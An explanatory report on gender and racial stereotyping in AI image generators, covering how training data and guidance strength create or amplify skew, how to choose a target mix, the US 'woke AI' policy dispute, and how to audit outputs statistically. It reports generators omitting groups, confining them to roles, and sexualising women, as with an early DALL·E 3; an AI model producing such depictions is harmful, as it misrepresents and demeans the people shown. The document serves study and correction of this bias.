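# Stereotyped people in AI-generated images, and diverse data collection as a remedy

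## How an image generator learns what a doctor looks like

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Many generators draw a man nearly every time they are given the prompt "a photo of a doctor", although it doesn't specify a gender. Researchers call this representational bias, meaning a skew in who appears, or in how a group appears, that the user did not ask for. Much of it comes from the images a generator learned from, and some comes from the way the program makes a picture.

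### Training pairs and the text encoder

An image generator learns from images paired with captions, and developers need a great many of these pairs. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) released an open collection of 103.8 million pairs, filtered from 2.9 billion. Most of the raw captions were alt text, the short description attached to an image on a web page. Alt text often describes the image poorly, so the researchers had several AI models write longer captions.

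What an image generator learns depends as much on captions as on pictures. For example, a photograph of a man in a white coat might have the caption "a doctor smiling at the camera". The caption doesn't mention his gender, so the model learns to associate his male appearance with the word "doctor". If the caption were "a male doctor smiling at the camera", the model could link that appearance to the word "male".

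A text encoder, itself a neural network, converts a caption into lists of numbers for the image-making part of the system. Related phrases get similar numbers, so "physician" ends up close to "doctor". Developers often use an existing language model as the encoder, without training it further. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026), for example, uses a small, frozen version of the language model Qwen3.

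An image generator inherits associations from any pretrained encoder it uses. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, has guided many generators. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) summarises earlier work by Wolfe and Caliskan reporting that CLIP attaches the plain label "person" more readily to white and male faces than to others. Some of the skew can therefore exist before the generator's own training begins. For this reason, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) describe image generators in *Stable Bias* as assemblies of parts, and warn that it is hard to work out which part produced a given bias.

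### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or closely related models. During training, software mixes a known amount of random noise into an image and passes the result, with the encoded caption, to a neural network that estimates the noise. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) writes the noisy image as z = αx + σε, where x is the original image, ε is the noise, and α and σ set the proportions of the two. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate, ε_θ(z, c), and the true noise ε, where c is the caption.

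That formula has no term for who is in the picture. But when the noise is heavy, little of the original image remains, so the best estimate depends on what images with that caption usually look like. If most of the "doctor" images show men, the estimate leans towards a man.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so one prompt can yield a man nine times and a woman the tenth.

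The generator fills in details the prompt leaves out as it produces the image. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the finished image from the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through its 28 steps. Facts stated in the prompt were about equally readable at steps 6, 13 and 21, while details missing from the prompt mostly became easier to read at later steps. Layout and lighting were largely readable early, but answers about clothing, hair and colour improved considerably at later steps. This is only indirect evidence of when the generator settles a detail, since the information may be present before the language model can extract it.

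Some newer generators instead predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. They also have to fill in the details that a short prompt leaves out.

### What the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a photo of a doctor" is underspecified because it leaves open who appears. A novelist can write about a doctor without mentioning gender or skin tone, but a photograph of a face has to show some skin tone and some apparent age, and most viewers will also read a gender into it.

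*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) argues that the problem is unavoidable because any description of reasonable length omits most of what a picture shows. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies some cutting tool without naming one. A system has to fill in the tool, and it fills in a doctor's gender in the same way, where the paper sees a risk of repeating social stereotypes. *Imagen 3* (2024), by Google's developers, also describes filling in the unstated parts of a scene as part of the task.

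Balestrio measured what two commercial products generate when the prompt gives almost no detail. In January 2026 he generated 400 images from each product for each of four prompts, adding only the word "photorealistic", and used a classifier to label perceived gender. The classifier bases its labels on how a face looks, which is not a sure guide to anyone's identity.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
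|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The share of men in GPT Image 1.5's images varied by more than 70 percentage points across these four phrases, which most users would treat as interchangeable. Overall, the two products leaned in opposite directions on gender, but the classifier labelled about 96% of the people white in both. Balestrio tested the products from outside, so his figures don't show whether the defaults come from the training pairs, from later tuning, or from prompt rewriting, in which the product changes the user's request before passing it to the image model.

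### Copying the mix, or exaggerating it

In a hypothetical training set of 100 images of doctors, 75 show men and 25 show women. A model that copies these proportions will draw a woman in about 25 of every 100 pictures, while one that always draws the most common case will draw only men. A model between these two will draw a woman in fewer than 25, so its output will be more skewed than its training images. Researchers call this bias amplification.

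One setting can move a finished model along that range: the strength of guidance, which controls how hard the program pushes a picture towards the prompt. To make guidance possible, developers delete the caption from a small share of training pairs (10% in *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion*), so the network also learns to remove noise with no caption at all. At each step of generation it then makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

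guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Guidance is off at w = 1. Users raise w because the pictures become sharper and fit the prompt better, but they also become less varied. Ho and Salimans presented the method as this trade-off. The default w is 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.0 in FLUX.2.

In the ideal case, guidance makes the chance of an image proportional to p(x) × p(c|x)^w. Here p(x) is how common the image is when there is no prompt, and p(c|x) is how strongly the image suggests the caption. Suppose that without a prompt the model draws men and women equally often. Since doctors in the training set are men by three to one, a picture of a man suggests "doctor" three times as strongly as a picture of a woman. At w = 1 the output is three men to one woman. At w = 2 it is nine to one, or 10% women, and at w = 3 it is 27 to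 one, under 4%. The training data are the same throughout. (The sum treats all pictures of men as equally doctor-like, and real software only approximates the formula, so these numbers show the direction and not the size of the effect.)

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the same mechanism more generally, saying that guidance concentrates outputs around dominant cases and suppresses rare ones. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) suggest that guidance steers outputs towards the average member of a category, which in skewed data is usually the stereotyped one.

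The best direct test is in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used a toy dataset of handwritten digits. Each digit stood for an occupation, and its colour, red or green, stood for gender. The share of red ran from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. With guidance off, the model's output stayed about 2 percentage points from the training proportions. The gap widened as guidance rose, with about two thirds of the change coming between the two lowest settings. On FLUX.2, across 33 occupations, changing only the guidance strength moved the share of women by an average of 15.9 points between its lowest and highest values.

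Guidance can also favour the minority, depending on how the mix of men and women for "doctor" compares with the mix the model draws without a prompt. If 75% of the doctors in the training data were men, but 80% of the unprompted pictures were of men, the formula at w = 2 would raise the share of women doctors from 25% to about 31%. If 60% of the unprompted pictures were of women instead, that share would fall to about 7%.

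Kim and colleagues found that the unprompted output of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 leans female, and that guidance then pushes occupations towards men more strongly than towards women. They suspect that the female lean is a side effect of someone rebalancing the training, but they can't check because neither model's training data are public. If they are right, a developer could add images of women in general and end up with fewer women among the generated doctors. The pattern is even less consistent with four racial groups. For "scientist" and "singer" in Stable Diffusion 3, the majority group's share fell as guidance increased.

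Roos and colleagues report that other settings used when running a model, such as how much fresh noise the program adds between steps, can also raise or lower its bias without retraining. Anyone comparing images of doctors from before and after a correction has to keep those settings the same.

### Where the training images come from

Training images come from four main kinds of source, and many collections mix them.

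- Web scrapes are the largest: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 learned from the 2.3 billion English-language pairs of a scrape named LAION-5B, according to *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023).
- Licensed stock libraries sell photographs that already carry descriptions, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists licensed material alongside public material without naming the suppliers.
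- Commissioned photographs are pictures that a developer pays people to take or pose for, which is slow but lets the developer decide in advance who appears and in what role.
- Generated images come from other image models, and they make up about 13% of the collection that Aubin and colleagues released.

Generated images can pass on a model's defaults to models trained on them. If a model nearly always draws doctors as men, its pictures of doctors will add mostly men to the next training set, however many pictures a developer generates.

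### Missing, confined to certain roles, or drawn badly

People use "bias" for at least three different faults in the output, and a generator can have one without the others.

Generated images may leave out a group entirely. In Balestrio's test, the classifier found no Black people among 1,600 images from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and no Middle Eastern people among 1,600 from GPT Image 1.5. Images can also skew toward young and light-skinned people. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), human raters judged 74% of the generated people to be between 18 and 34 and placed 86.5% in the three lightest categories of the six-step Fitzpatrick skin scale.

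An image generator may show a group only in certain roles. If it draws women as nurses and men as surgeons, it could still produce equal numbers of each, so counting women and men across all its images would not reveal the stereotype. Training data can have the same problem. Aubin and colleagues used a model to label about 5 million of their images and found gender roughly balanced overall, but they could not tell from this how many of the doctors were women. Balestrio cites studies of medical image collections in which darker skin was either absent or appeared only in pictures of disease. A model trained on the second kind of collection would learn from pictures of dark-skinned patients but hardly any of dark-skinned doctors.

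A group may also appear in the right role but be drawn badly, as a caricature, with less care, or in a sexualised way. OpenAI reported that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images from harmless prompts, including one about a person having a picnic, and that the problem was worst for women. The model also associated blindness and deafness with particular objects that don't represent blind or deaf people well. Balestrio saw a milder form of the problem in 2026, when women often wore visible make-up, unlike the men. A set of images of doctors could be half women and still have this fault if the men are examining patients while the women pose for the camera.

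## Deciding what mix of people the images should show

If a generator draws men in 90 of every 100 pictures of doctors, most people would call that skewed, but they may not agree on what the number should be. That depends on the reference distribution, the mix of people they compare the pictures with. The main candidates are the current workforce, equal shares, the training data, and a target the user states. Anyone planning a correction has to choose one first, because reaching 38% women requires different images than reaching 50% does.

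### The present workforce

About 38% of physicians in the United States are women, so by this standard about 38 of every 100 generated doctors should be women. The pictures then give viewers a true impression of the profession, and the developer doesn't have to make up the figure. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, compared 43 occupations with US labour statistics. The share of women came within five percentage points of the real one for eight occupations in DALL·E 2 and for seven in Stable Diffusion. (Both models are now several generations old.)

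Any such figure describes only one country, though. Women are a majority of doctors in Latvia and Estonia but a minority in Japan. Sometimes the prompt indicates the country, as when researchers writing in *The BMJ* asked for NHS, UK and US doctors. Otherwise the developer has to pick one, perhaps the user's own, as Adobe does when it adjusts its generator's output.

A more serious objection is that a workforce reflects decades of admissions and hiring, including discrimination. A generator that matches it will keep showing that history to people who are now choosing a career. For some prompts, official statistics are a bad guide. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, tested the prompt "a person suspected of a crime". They chose not to base their target on arrest records, which partly reflect how the police operate, and aimed for equal shares of six skin types instead.

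### Equal shares

Showing each group equally often requires no statistics and never goes out of date. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" gives no reason to prefer a man or a woman, so the generator draws a man half the time and a woman half the time. If pictures influence what people believe about a job, a balanced set might also weaken the stereotype.

One objection to showing equal numbers of women and men is that it can misrepresent who actually works in a profession. Someone who sees as many women as men among generated surgeons or chief executives could conclude that those professions no longer have a gender gap.

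Users may also like balanced results less. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) varied the share of women in sets of eight search results and asked people to rate the sets. For occupations where most workers are men, people gave higher ratings to sets with more men. The researchers doubted that balance would lower the ratings much if the pictures of the less common gender looked equally professional. In the search results they collected, those pictures often looked less professional. Many of the female construction workers, for example, were sexualised caricatures.

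Developers who want equal representation must also decide which groups should be equal. If a developer gives equal shares to White, Black, Asian and other doctors, a quarter of the doctors will be Asian. If the developer then splits "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian, each of the five groups gets 20%, and the Asian share rises to 40% even though the goal of equal shares hasn't changed.

### The training data

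Comparing the output with the training data shows only whether the model copied the skew in that data or exaggerated it. Of the four comparisons, only this one can detect such exaggeration, known as bias amplification, and a developer needs the result to judge whether changing the training images is likely to be enough.

Matching the training data is a poor goal, however. A model trained on images in which 95% of doctors are men would meet it by drawing 95% of doctors as men. Pictures on the web also tend to show more men than the workforce does. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared Google Images with US labour statistics for 685 occupations. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the average was 0.08 in the statistics and 0.15 in Google Images, or roughly 54% and 57.5% men. A generator that copied those images perfectly would therefore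 show a higher share of men than the workforce has. Outsiders often can't compare a model's images with its training data, because many developers keep that data secret.

### A target the user sets

Nizam and Davis argue that no single mix of people is right for every purpose, so the user should state the mix they want and check the images against it. In their system, a user can ask for equal shares, for the statistics of a particular country or the world, or for some other mix. A language model looks up figures where it needs them and records its sources and a confidence score. It then writes a separate prompt for each group, and the system generates images in the chosen proportions.

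In the example for "doctor", the language model returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. Equal shares among the same four groups would raise the Black share to 25%, more than four times the model's figure.

To measure how well the pictures match a target, Nizam and Davis add up the squared gaps:

alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the share of group i in the pictures and qᵢ is its share in the target. They tested ten high-status occupations, including doctor, on a version of Stable Diffusion, with 50 pictures per occupation before the change and 50 after. With equal shares as the target, the two darkest of the six skin types rose from under 2% of pictures to 30%. The error, calculated over light, medium and dark skin, fell from 0.179 to 0.023. They didn't calculate the error for targets based on racial statistics, because a racial label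 doesn't correspond to one skin tone.

As a stress test, the researchers set a target of 80% Black people for high-status prompts, and 43 of 50 pictures showed people with the darkest skin type. A user could just as easily ask for no Black people, and the researchers acknowledge the danger that users could choose a mix that excludes people.

Most users will never state a target, so the system needs a default. In these experiments, the default was worldwide statistics if the language model could find them and equal shares of skin types if it couldn't. The developer therefore still makes the choice for most people, although users can see it and change it.

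### One generator, several verdicts

Suppose 38% of a generator's pictures of doctors show women. The table compares that share with five possible references. The training-data figures and the hospital are hypothetical.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Gap in the output | Alignment error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 38% | 0 points | 0 | Matches |
| Equal shares | 50% | −12 points | 0.029 | Too few women |
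| Training data, version A | 25% | +13 points | 0.034 | Reduces the skew of its data |
| Training data, version B | 45% | −7 points | 0.010 | Amplifies the skew of its data |
| User illustrating a hospital where 60% of doctors are women | 60% | −22 points | 0.097 | Too few women |

The pictures are the same in every row, so calling this generator "biased" or "unbiased" is incomplete without naming the reference. The alignment error alone isn't enough either, because squaring the gaps removes their direction. Version A has a larger error than version B, but the model made the skew worse only in version B.

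The disparate impact ratio divides the share of the less-shown group by the share of the more-shown group, so its built-in reference is equal shares. For this generator the ratio is 38 ÷ 62, or 0.61. That is well below the 0.8 that many people treat as the minimum, but the US medical profession itself would get the same score.

Disagreement about the target mix matters less when the skew is extreme. A generator that shows a woman in two out of 100 pictures of doctors falls far short of women's 38% share of doctors in the United States, of an equal 50% share, and of almost any target a user would state. The developer can start collecting pictures of women doctors before choosing a target.

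### A fair set and a fair picture

All of these references apply only to sets of pictures, so one picture of a male doctor is not evidence of bias. Even four men in a row are weak evidence. A generator that draws women 38% of the time will produce all men in about 15% of batches of four (0.62⁴), while one that draws women 10% of the time will do so in about 66%.

The difference also affects how a product should apply a target. Nizam and Davis multiply each group's share by the number of pictures and round to a whole number. For 50 pictures and a target of 38% women, that gives 19 women. For a single picture, 0.38 rounds to zero, so every user who asked for one doctor would get a man. A service that makes one picture at a time would have to choose at random, with a 38% chance of a woman, or keep count across many requests.

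In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) showed the overall tendency of a set of images in one picture. They generated many portraits from the same prompt, lined up the faces and took the median value of each pixel. They did this for 40 prompts in Stable Diffusion XL, and a classifier labelled only six of the 40 blended faces as women. In a test with 291 people, viewers recognised the biases as well from these portraits as from a table, in 32% less time. But a blended face can't show proportions, because a set with 62% men and one with 95% men might both produce a man's face.

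A single picture can still portray someone unfairly, for instance as a caricature. If it shows many people, such as 20 doctors at a conference, the question of what share each group should have also applies within the picture.

### When the prompt is specific

A reference distribution should determine only the attributes that the prompt leaves open. The prompt "a female doctor" already fixes gender. "Elizabeth Blackwell" refers to a specific person, the first woman to earn a medical degree in the United States, so a generator that varied her gender or race would be wrong.

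Historical prompts often determine the mix of people even when they name nobody. Images of "surgeons in the American Civil War" should reflect the people who did that job at that time, almost all of whom were men. Showing equal shares of men and women, or the shares in today's workforce, would badly misinform the viewer. An occasional woman wouldn't be an error, since Mary Walker served as a surgeon with the Union army.

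Google's Gemini had this problem in 2024, when it applied a rule to show varied people to historical figures. A developer can avoid it by first checking whether the prompt names a person, period, place or event, but this check won't catch every case. For example, "An old photograph of a doctor" suggests a period without naming one, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give that.

### Do skewed pictures affect the people who see them?

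The choice of reference matters more if pictures change what viewers believe or do. Three sets of experiments found that they can, though the effects were small.

In the most direct test, Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the percentage of women in various occupations, and hid the purpose by also asking about education and prestige. Two weeks later, the same people looked at eight image search results with an altered share of women and immediately gave a new estimate. Their first estimate was by far the best predictor of their second, but the second also rose by about 0.7 points for every 10 percentage points more women in the pictures. Going from all men to all women would move it by about 7 points. If the same relationship held for generated doctors, raising the share of women from 10% to 38% would shift a viewer's estimate by about two points. These figures are for seeing a single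 set of pictures, and the experiment didn't test whether the change lasted or built up.

Guilbeault and colleagues compared pictures with text in an experiment with 450 people, of whom 423 finished. People in one group looked up 22 occupations each on Google Images, and those in another did the same on Google News, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), the average strength was 0.06 higher in the image group than in either of the others.

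People in the image group also showed more implicit bias than the control group on a timed word-sorting test, and they still did three days later. They didn't differ statistically significantly from the text group, and the researchers call the implicit results only suggestive. The experiment is also limited evidence for correcting a generator, because it compared skewed pictures with text that often didn't mention gender, and no group saw a balanced set of pictures.

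Both experiments used ordinary search results. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) used AI-generated faces but studied attractiveness, not the share of women. They first collected faces from 27 generators, using prompts that never mentioned beauty. Twenty-three of the generators had enough rated pictures to compare with photographs of real people. Human raters found the faces from all 23 more attractive than the photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

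They then asked 570 US adults to judge applicants for a customer service job. Each person saw eight applicants with real faces, lightly retouched faces or AI-generated faces, mixed in with 12 real applicants who were the same for everyone. The people who had seen AI faces judged those 12 more harshly:

- They would have interviewed 72.5% of them, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw only real faces.
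- Their ratings were 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness, both on seven-point scales.
- Retouched faces had no such effect.

So the way a generator depicts people can affect how viewers judge someone who isn't in the pictures. But the researchers deliberately picked very attractive AI faces, with an average rating of 5.75 against 2.99 for the real ones, and they tested only one job in one session. The AI and real faces also differed in racial mix and polish, so attractiveness may not be the whole cause. Because both sets had four men and four women, the experiment can't show what happens when a generator draws too few women.

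The audit is relevant to choosing a target because a developer could show equal numbers of Black and White doctors and still present one group more flatteringly. On the main automated measure, the gap in attractiveness scores between White and Black faces was more than twice as large among generated faces as among photographs. The automated scores agree only moderately with human ratings, but the direction of the difference was the same for every generator.

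None of these experiments followed viewers for more than three days after they saw the pictures. The effects could fade quickly, as most impressions do, or they could add up, because people see far more pictures than any of the experiments showed them.

### The political dispute

In the United States, the choice of reference has become a political issue. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models built to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Its definition of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" in AI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Trump said at the signing that Americans "do not want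 woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

Supporters of the order reasonably object to hidden changes. A user who asks for the Founding Fathers wants them shown as they were, and a user who asks for a doctor may not want a company to decide, without telling them, that half of all doctors should be women. The order makes an exception for judgements that the user asks for or can readily see. A published target, or one that the user sets, seems to fit that exception better than a secret instruction.

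A generator has no neutral setting to return to. Of the two commercial products tested in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, one leaned towards men and the other heavily towards women when the prompt didn't specify who to show. A generator that nearly always draws doctors as men is also inaccurate, and raising the share of women among them to 38% would make it more accurate by the workforce standard. It is unclear from the order whether such a correction would count as manipulation.

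Critics also object to giving the government power to judge neutrality. In August 2026, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations opposed draft contract terms from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. They argued that terms such as "objectivity" and "ideological neutrality" had no workable definition, so officials could apply their own tests, end a contract and make the company pay for removing its model. That might push developers to follow the politics of whichever administration is in office. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the same draft (Will, 2026).

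Hickok (2026) sees the opposite weakness in the White House's guidance to agencies, which she says lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. The budget director, Vought (2025), issued that guidance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for carrying them out. The guidance mostly requires companies to hand over documents about how they built and tested a model. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance bans no particular model.

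The order's binding rules cover models that produce language. Vought tells agencies to apply the guidance to image generators only "where practicable", when they decide what documents to request. Private customers can choose any mix of people they like. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The GSA issued its contract clause at the start of October 2026, after taking up some of the public comments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives the effective date as 19 October.

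## Counting who appears in the images

After choosing a target mix, a developer needs to know how far the generator is from it. The way to find out is to generate many images and count who appears in them, which researchers call an output audit. Anyone who can use the generator can do this, without seeing the model or its training data. The usual steps are:

1. Choose the occupations and look up the reference figure for each.
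2. Write several prompts per occupation that don't mention gender or race.
3. Fix the number of images per prompt and, where the software allows it, the random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting noise).
4. Label the perceived gender and perceived skin tone of the person in each image.
5. Set aside the images that nobody can label, and record how many there were.
6. Report each group's share with a margin of error.

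### Choosing occupations and prompts

An auditor who tests only "doctor" and gets mostly men can't tell whether the generator favours men as doctors or men in general. Testing other jobs helps to distinguish the two. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) chose ten occupations historically held mostly by men and ten held mostly by women.

Finding a workforce figure for each job is hard because one job title can cover occupations with very different shares of women. US statistics divide cleaners into janitors, of whom about 29% are women, and housekeeping cleaners, of whom about 89% are. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. The share of women among doctors also varies by specialty. Gupta and Brown give 22% for US surgeons, while BMJ Group, which publishes *The BMJ*, gives 66% for US paediatricians.

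The wording of a prompt can change how many men and women appear in the images, even when the prompt doesn't mention gender. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) found that "a surgeon" often produced a group of people, so they asked for "a portrait of a surgeon" instead. When they added the adjective "beautiful", 5% of the surgeons from the model FLUX.1-dev were men, compared with 67% when they added "corporate". Another model, Qwen-Image, drew every surgeon as a man whichever adjective they used. An audit that used only one prompt would miss this difference between the models.

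The language of the prompt can also affect who appears. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, gave five generators prompts in English and German for 151 occupations. Some of the German prompts used the masculine form of the job title, which many Germans read as covering everyone but which is hardly neutral. The effect on race was larger than the effect on gender, and the masculine form does not explain it. The share of white faces from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose from 68% with English prompts to 97% with German ones.

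Reusing the same seeds lets others reproduce the images. Gupta and Brown used the same 20 seeds for every model and occupation. Commercial products often don't let users set a seed, and they may draw on earlier conversations. When Sati Heer-Stavert, a GP at the University of Warwick, tested ChatGPT for *The BMJ* in December 2025, he switched off its saved memory and started a new chat for each image. Auditors of such products should also record the date, because a company can change the underlying system without changing the product's name.

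### How many images are enough

Heer-Stavert asked ChatGPT for 24 headshots of doctors and got six women, or 25%, whereas women make up 40% of the doctors on the UK specialist register. ChatGPT seems to draw too few women, though a generator with a 40% chance of drawing a woman each time would still produce six or fewer in about one in ten sets of 24.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true shares that fit a count reasonably well. For an observed share p in n images, one good method, the Wilson interval, is:

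[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If six of 24 images show women, the 95% confidence interval for the share of women runs from 12% to 45%. The table shows how the interval narrows as the number of images grows and the share stays at 25%.

| Images | Women | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 12% to 45% |
| 100 | 25 | 18% to 34% |
| 400 | 100 | 21% to 29% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 22% to 28% |

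Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many images. A hundred images per occupation are enough to show that a generator draws too few women if the true share is 10% and the target is 38%, but too few to reliably distinguish 33% from 38%.

Many audits use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which fails when p is close to 0 or 1. If a generator draws no women in 200 images, that formula gives a margin of zero, as if the auditor could be certain that the generator never draws women. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 2%.

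Both formulas assume that each image is a separate draw from the same mix, and most audits break this assumption. Heer-Stavert asked for images of doctors in eight specialties, with an NHS, a UK and a US version of each. All six women were in obstetrics and gynaecology or in paediatrics. With other specialties, the number of women might have been quite different.

Small samples also make it hard to measure the effect of wording. Gupta and Brown made 20 images with each of five prompts per occupation and measured how much the share of men varied between prompts. The average spread (a standard deviation) rose from 9.6 points in the oldest model to 13.3 in the newest, and they concluded that newer models are more sensitive to phrasing. But with 20 images per prompt, chance alone produces a spread of about 9 points when 80% of the images show men. Much of the variation they measured could therefore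 be noise.

### Labelling the people

Either people or software can label the images. With people, two raters normally work separately and then settle their disagreements. Researchers report how well they agreed as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction matters when nearly everyone in the images is a man, because raters will often agree by chance. Two raters who each label 93% of the images as men would agree on about 87% of them by chance. If they agree on 97%, κ is only 0.10 ÷ 0.13, or 0.77.

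Raters agree much more about gender than about race or age. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (2025), they disagreed about gender in one of 1,200 images, about ethnicity in 15% and about age in 19%. *Beyond the stereotypes*, an audit of anaesthesiologist images, reports kappas for race ranging from 0.13, barely better than chance, to 0.87. A difference of a few percentage points in the share of Asian doctors may therefore come from the raters rather than the generator. Skin tone scales at least describe something visible in the picture, although lighting affects how it looks.

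Software is faster than human labelling, and it is the only option for auditing millions of images. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a model to label images, after checking that it labelled 228 of 229 human-labelled images correctly. They first cropped the images around each person, because the model might otherwise guess "man" from a background such as an operating theatre and add its own stereotype to the count.

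Even a small error rate can distort the measured share of a small group. Suppose a classifier mislabels 4% of women as men and 4% of men as women. If 10% of the doctors in a set of images are women, it will label about 13% as women. If 2% are women, it will label almost 6% as women, nearly three times the true figure, because there are so many men to mislabel. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for it, but measuring that rate takes a reasonably large sample. Gupta and Brown checked 50 images by hand and found two errors, which is consistent with an accuracy anywhere from 87% to 99%.

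Most audits use only two gender labels. Girrbach and colleagues repeated their labelling with "nonbinary" as an option, and the software assigned it to 332 of 5.7 million detected people. They also checked a sample of the images it had labelled unclear and found that the people in them were blurred, distant or covered up rather than ambiguous in appearance. Nobody can tell from a face whether someone is non-binary, so a count like this can't measure how well a generator represents non-binary people.

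### Missing images

The images an auditor discards can also change the result. Girrbach and colleagues removed images that showed no one, no one whose gender was clear, or a man and a woman together. They lost 29% of 3.2 million images, but only about 6% of those for occupations. Images of surgeons are especially at risk of being discarded because surgeons wear masks. Vandewiele and colleagues labelled masked surgeons by majority vote instead of discarding them. They generated replacements for the 68 of 15,000 images that they couldn't use.

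Missing images can skew the count. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) got no image for 21.2% of their requests to Google's Nano Banana 2, mostly for prompts about race, religion and professions. If a product's safety filter blocks pictures of women more often than pictures of men, for instance because it more often judges them suggestive, the remaining images will show too many men.

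An auditor can at least calculate how much the missing images could change the result. Suppose 100 requests for a doctor return 79 images, and 20 of them (25%) show women. With all 100 images, the share could have been anywhere from 20%, if none of the 21 missing images showed women, to 41%, if all of them did. When the range is this wide, the auditor should report the number of missing images with the result.

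### Entropy and the disparate impact ratio

Shares are easy to read for one occupation but awkward for a hundred, so many audits reduce each set of images to a single number. Shannon entropy measures how evenly the images are spread across groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of group i. If 10% of the doctors are women, the women contribute 0.33 and the men 0.14, so H is 0.47. With two groups, H ranges from 0, when everyone is in the same group, to 1, when the groups are equal in size. With six skin types, dividing H by log₂ 6 keeps the maximum at 1.

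The disparate impact ratio, the smaller share over the larger, is 10 ÷ 90 for the same doctors, or 0.11.

| Women | Men | Entropy | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 38% | 62% | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Neither score shows which group is underrepresented, because a generator that draws 90% women gets the same scores as one that draws 90% men. Entropy also hardly changes near an even split. The US medical workforce, at 38% women, scores 0.96, while an even split scores 1. Entropy is therefore better for detecting a generator that always draws the same kind of person than for checking whether its images match a target share.

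The ratio has the opposite weakness. To reach the usual threshold of 0.8, the smaller group needs at least 44.4% of the images. A generator that is equally likely to show either group will fall short of that by chance in about 27% of audits with 100 images, so a ratio below 0.8 from a small sample isn't evidence of bias.

### What a count of heads leaves out

In *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026) used four tools to make 4,400 images in July and August 2025. They covered ten roles in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care, from trainee to head of department, because a head count alone doesn't show who holds the senior jobs. Overall, 68.5% of the people in the images were men.

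The paper reports the highest shares of men among heads of department, but its figures for images of one person only partly support this. In anaesthesia, the average share of men across the four tools rose with rank, from 61% among residents to 67% among specialists and 73% among heads. But in intensive care, 75% of the heads were men, compared with 80% of the fellows, who are still in training. Age followed rank more clearly. Fewer than 3% of the people looked over 60, and those who did were mainly in leadership roles.

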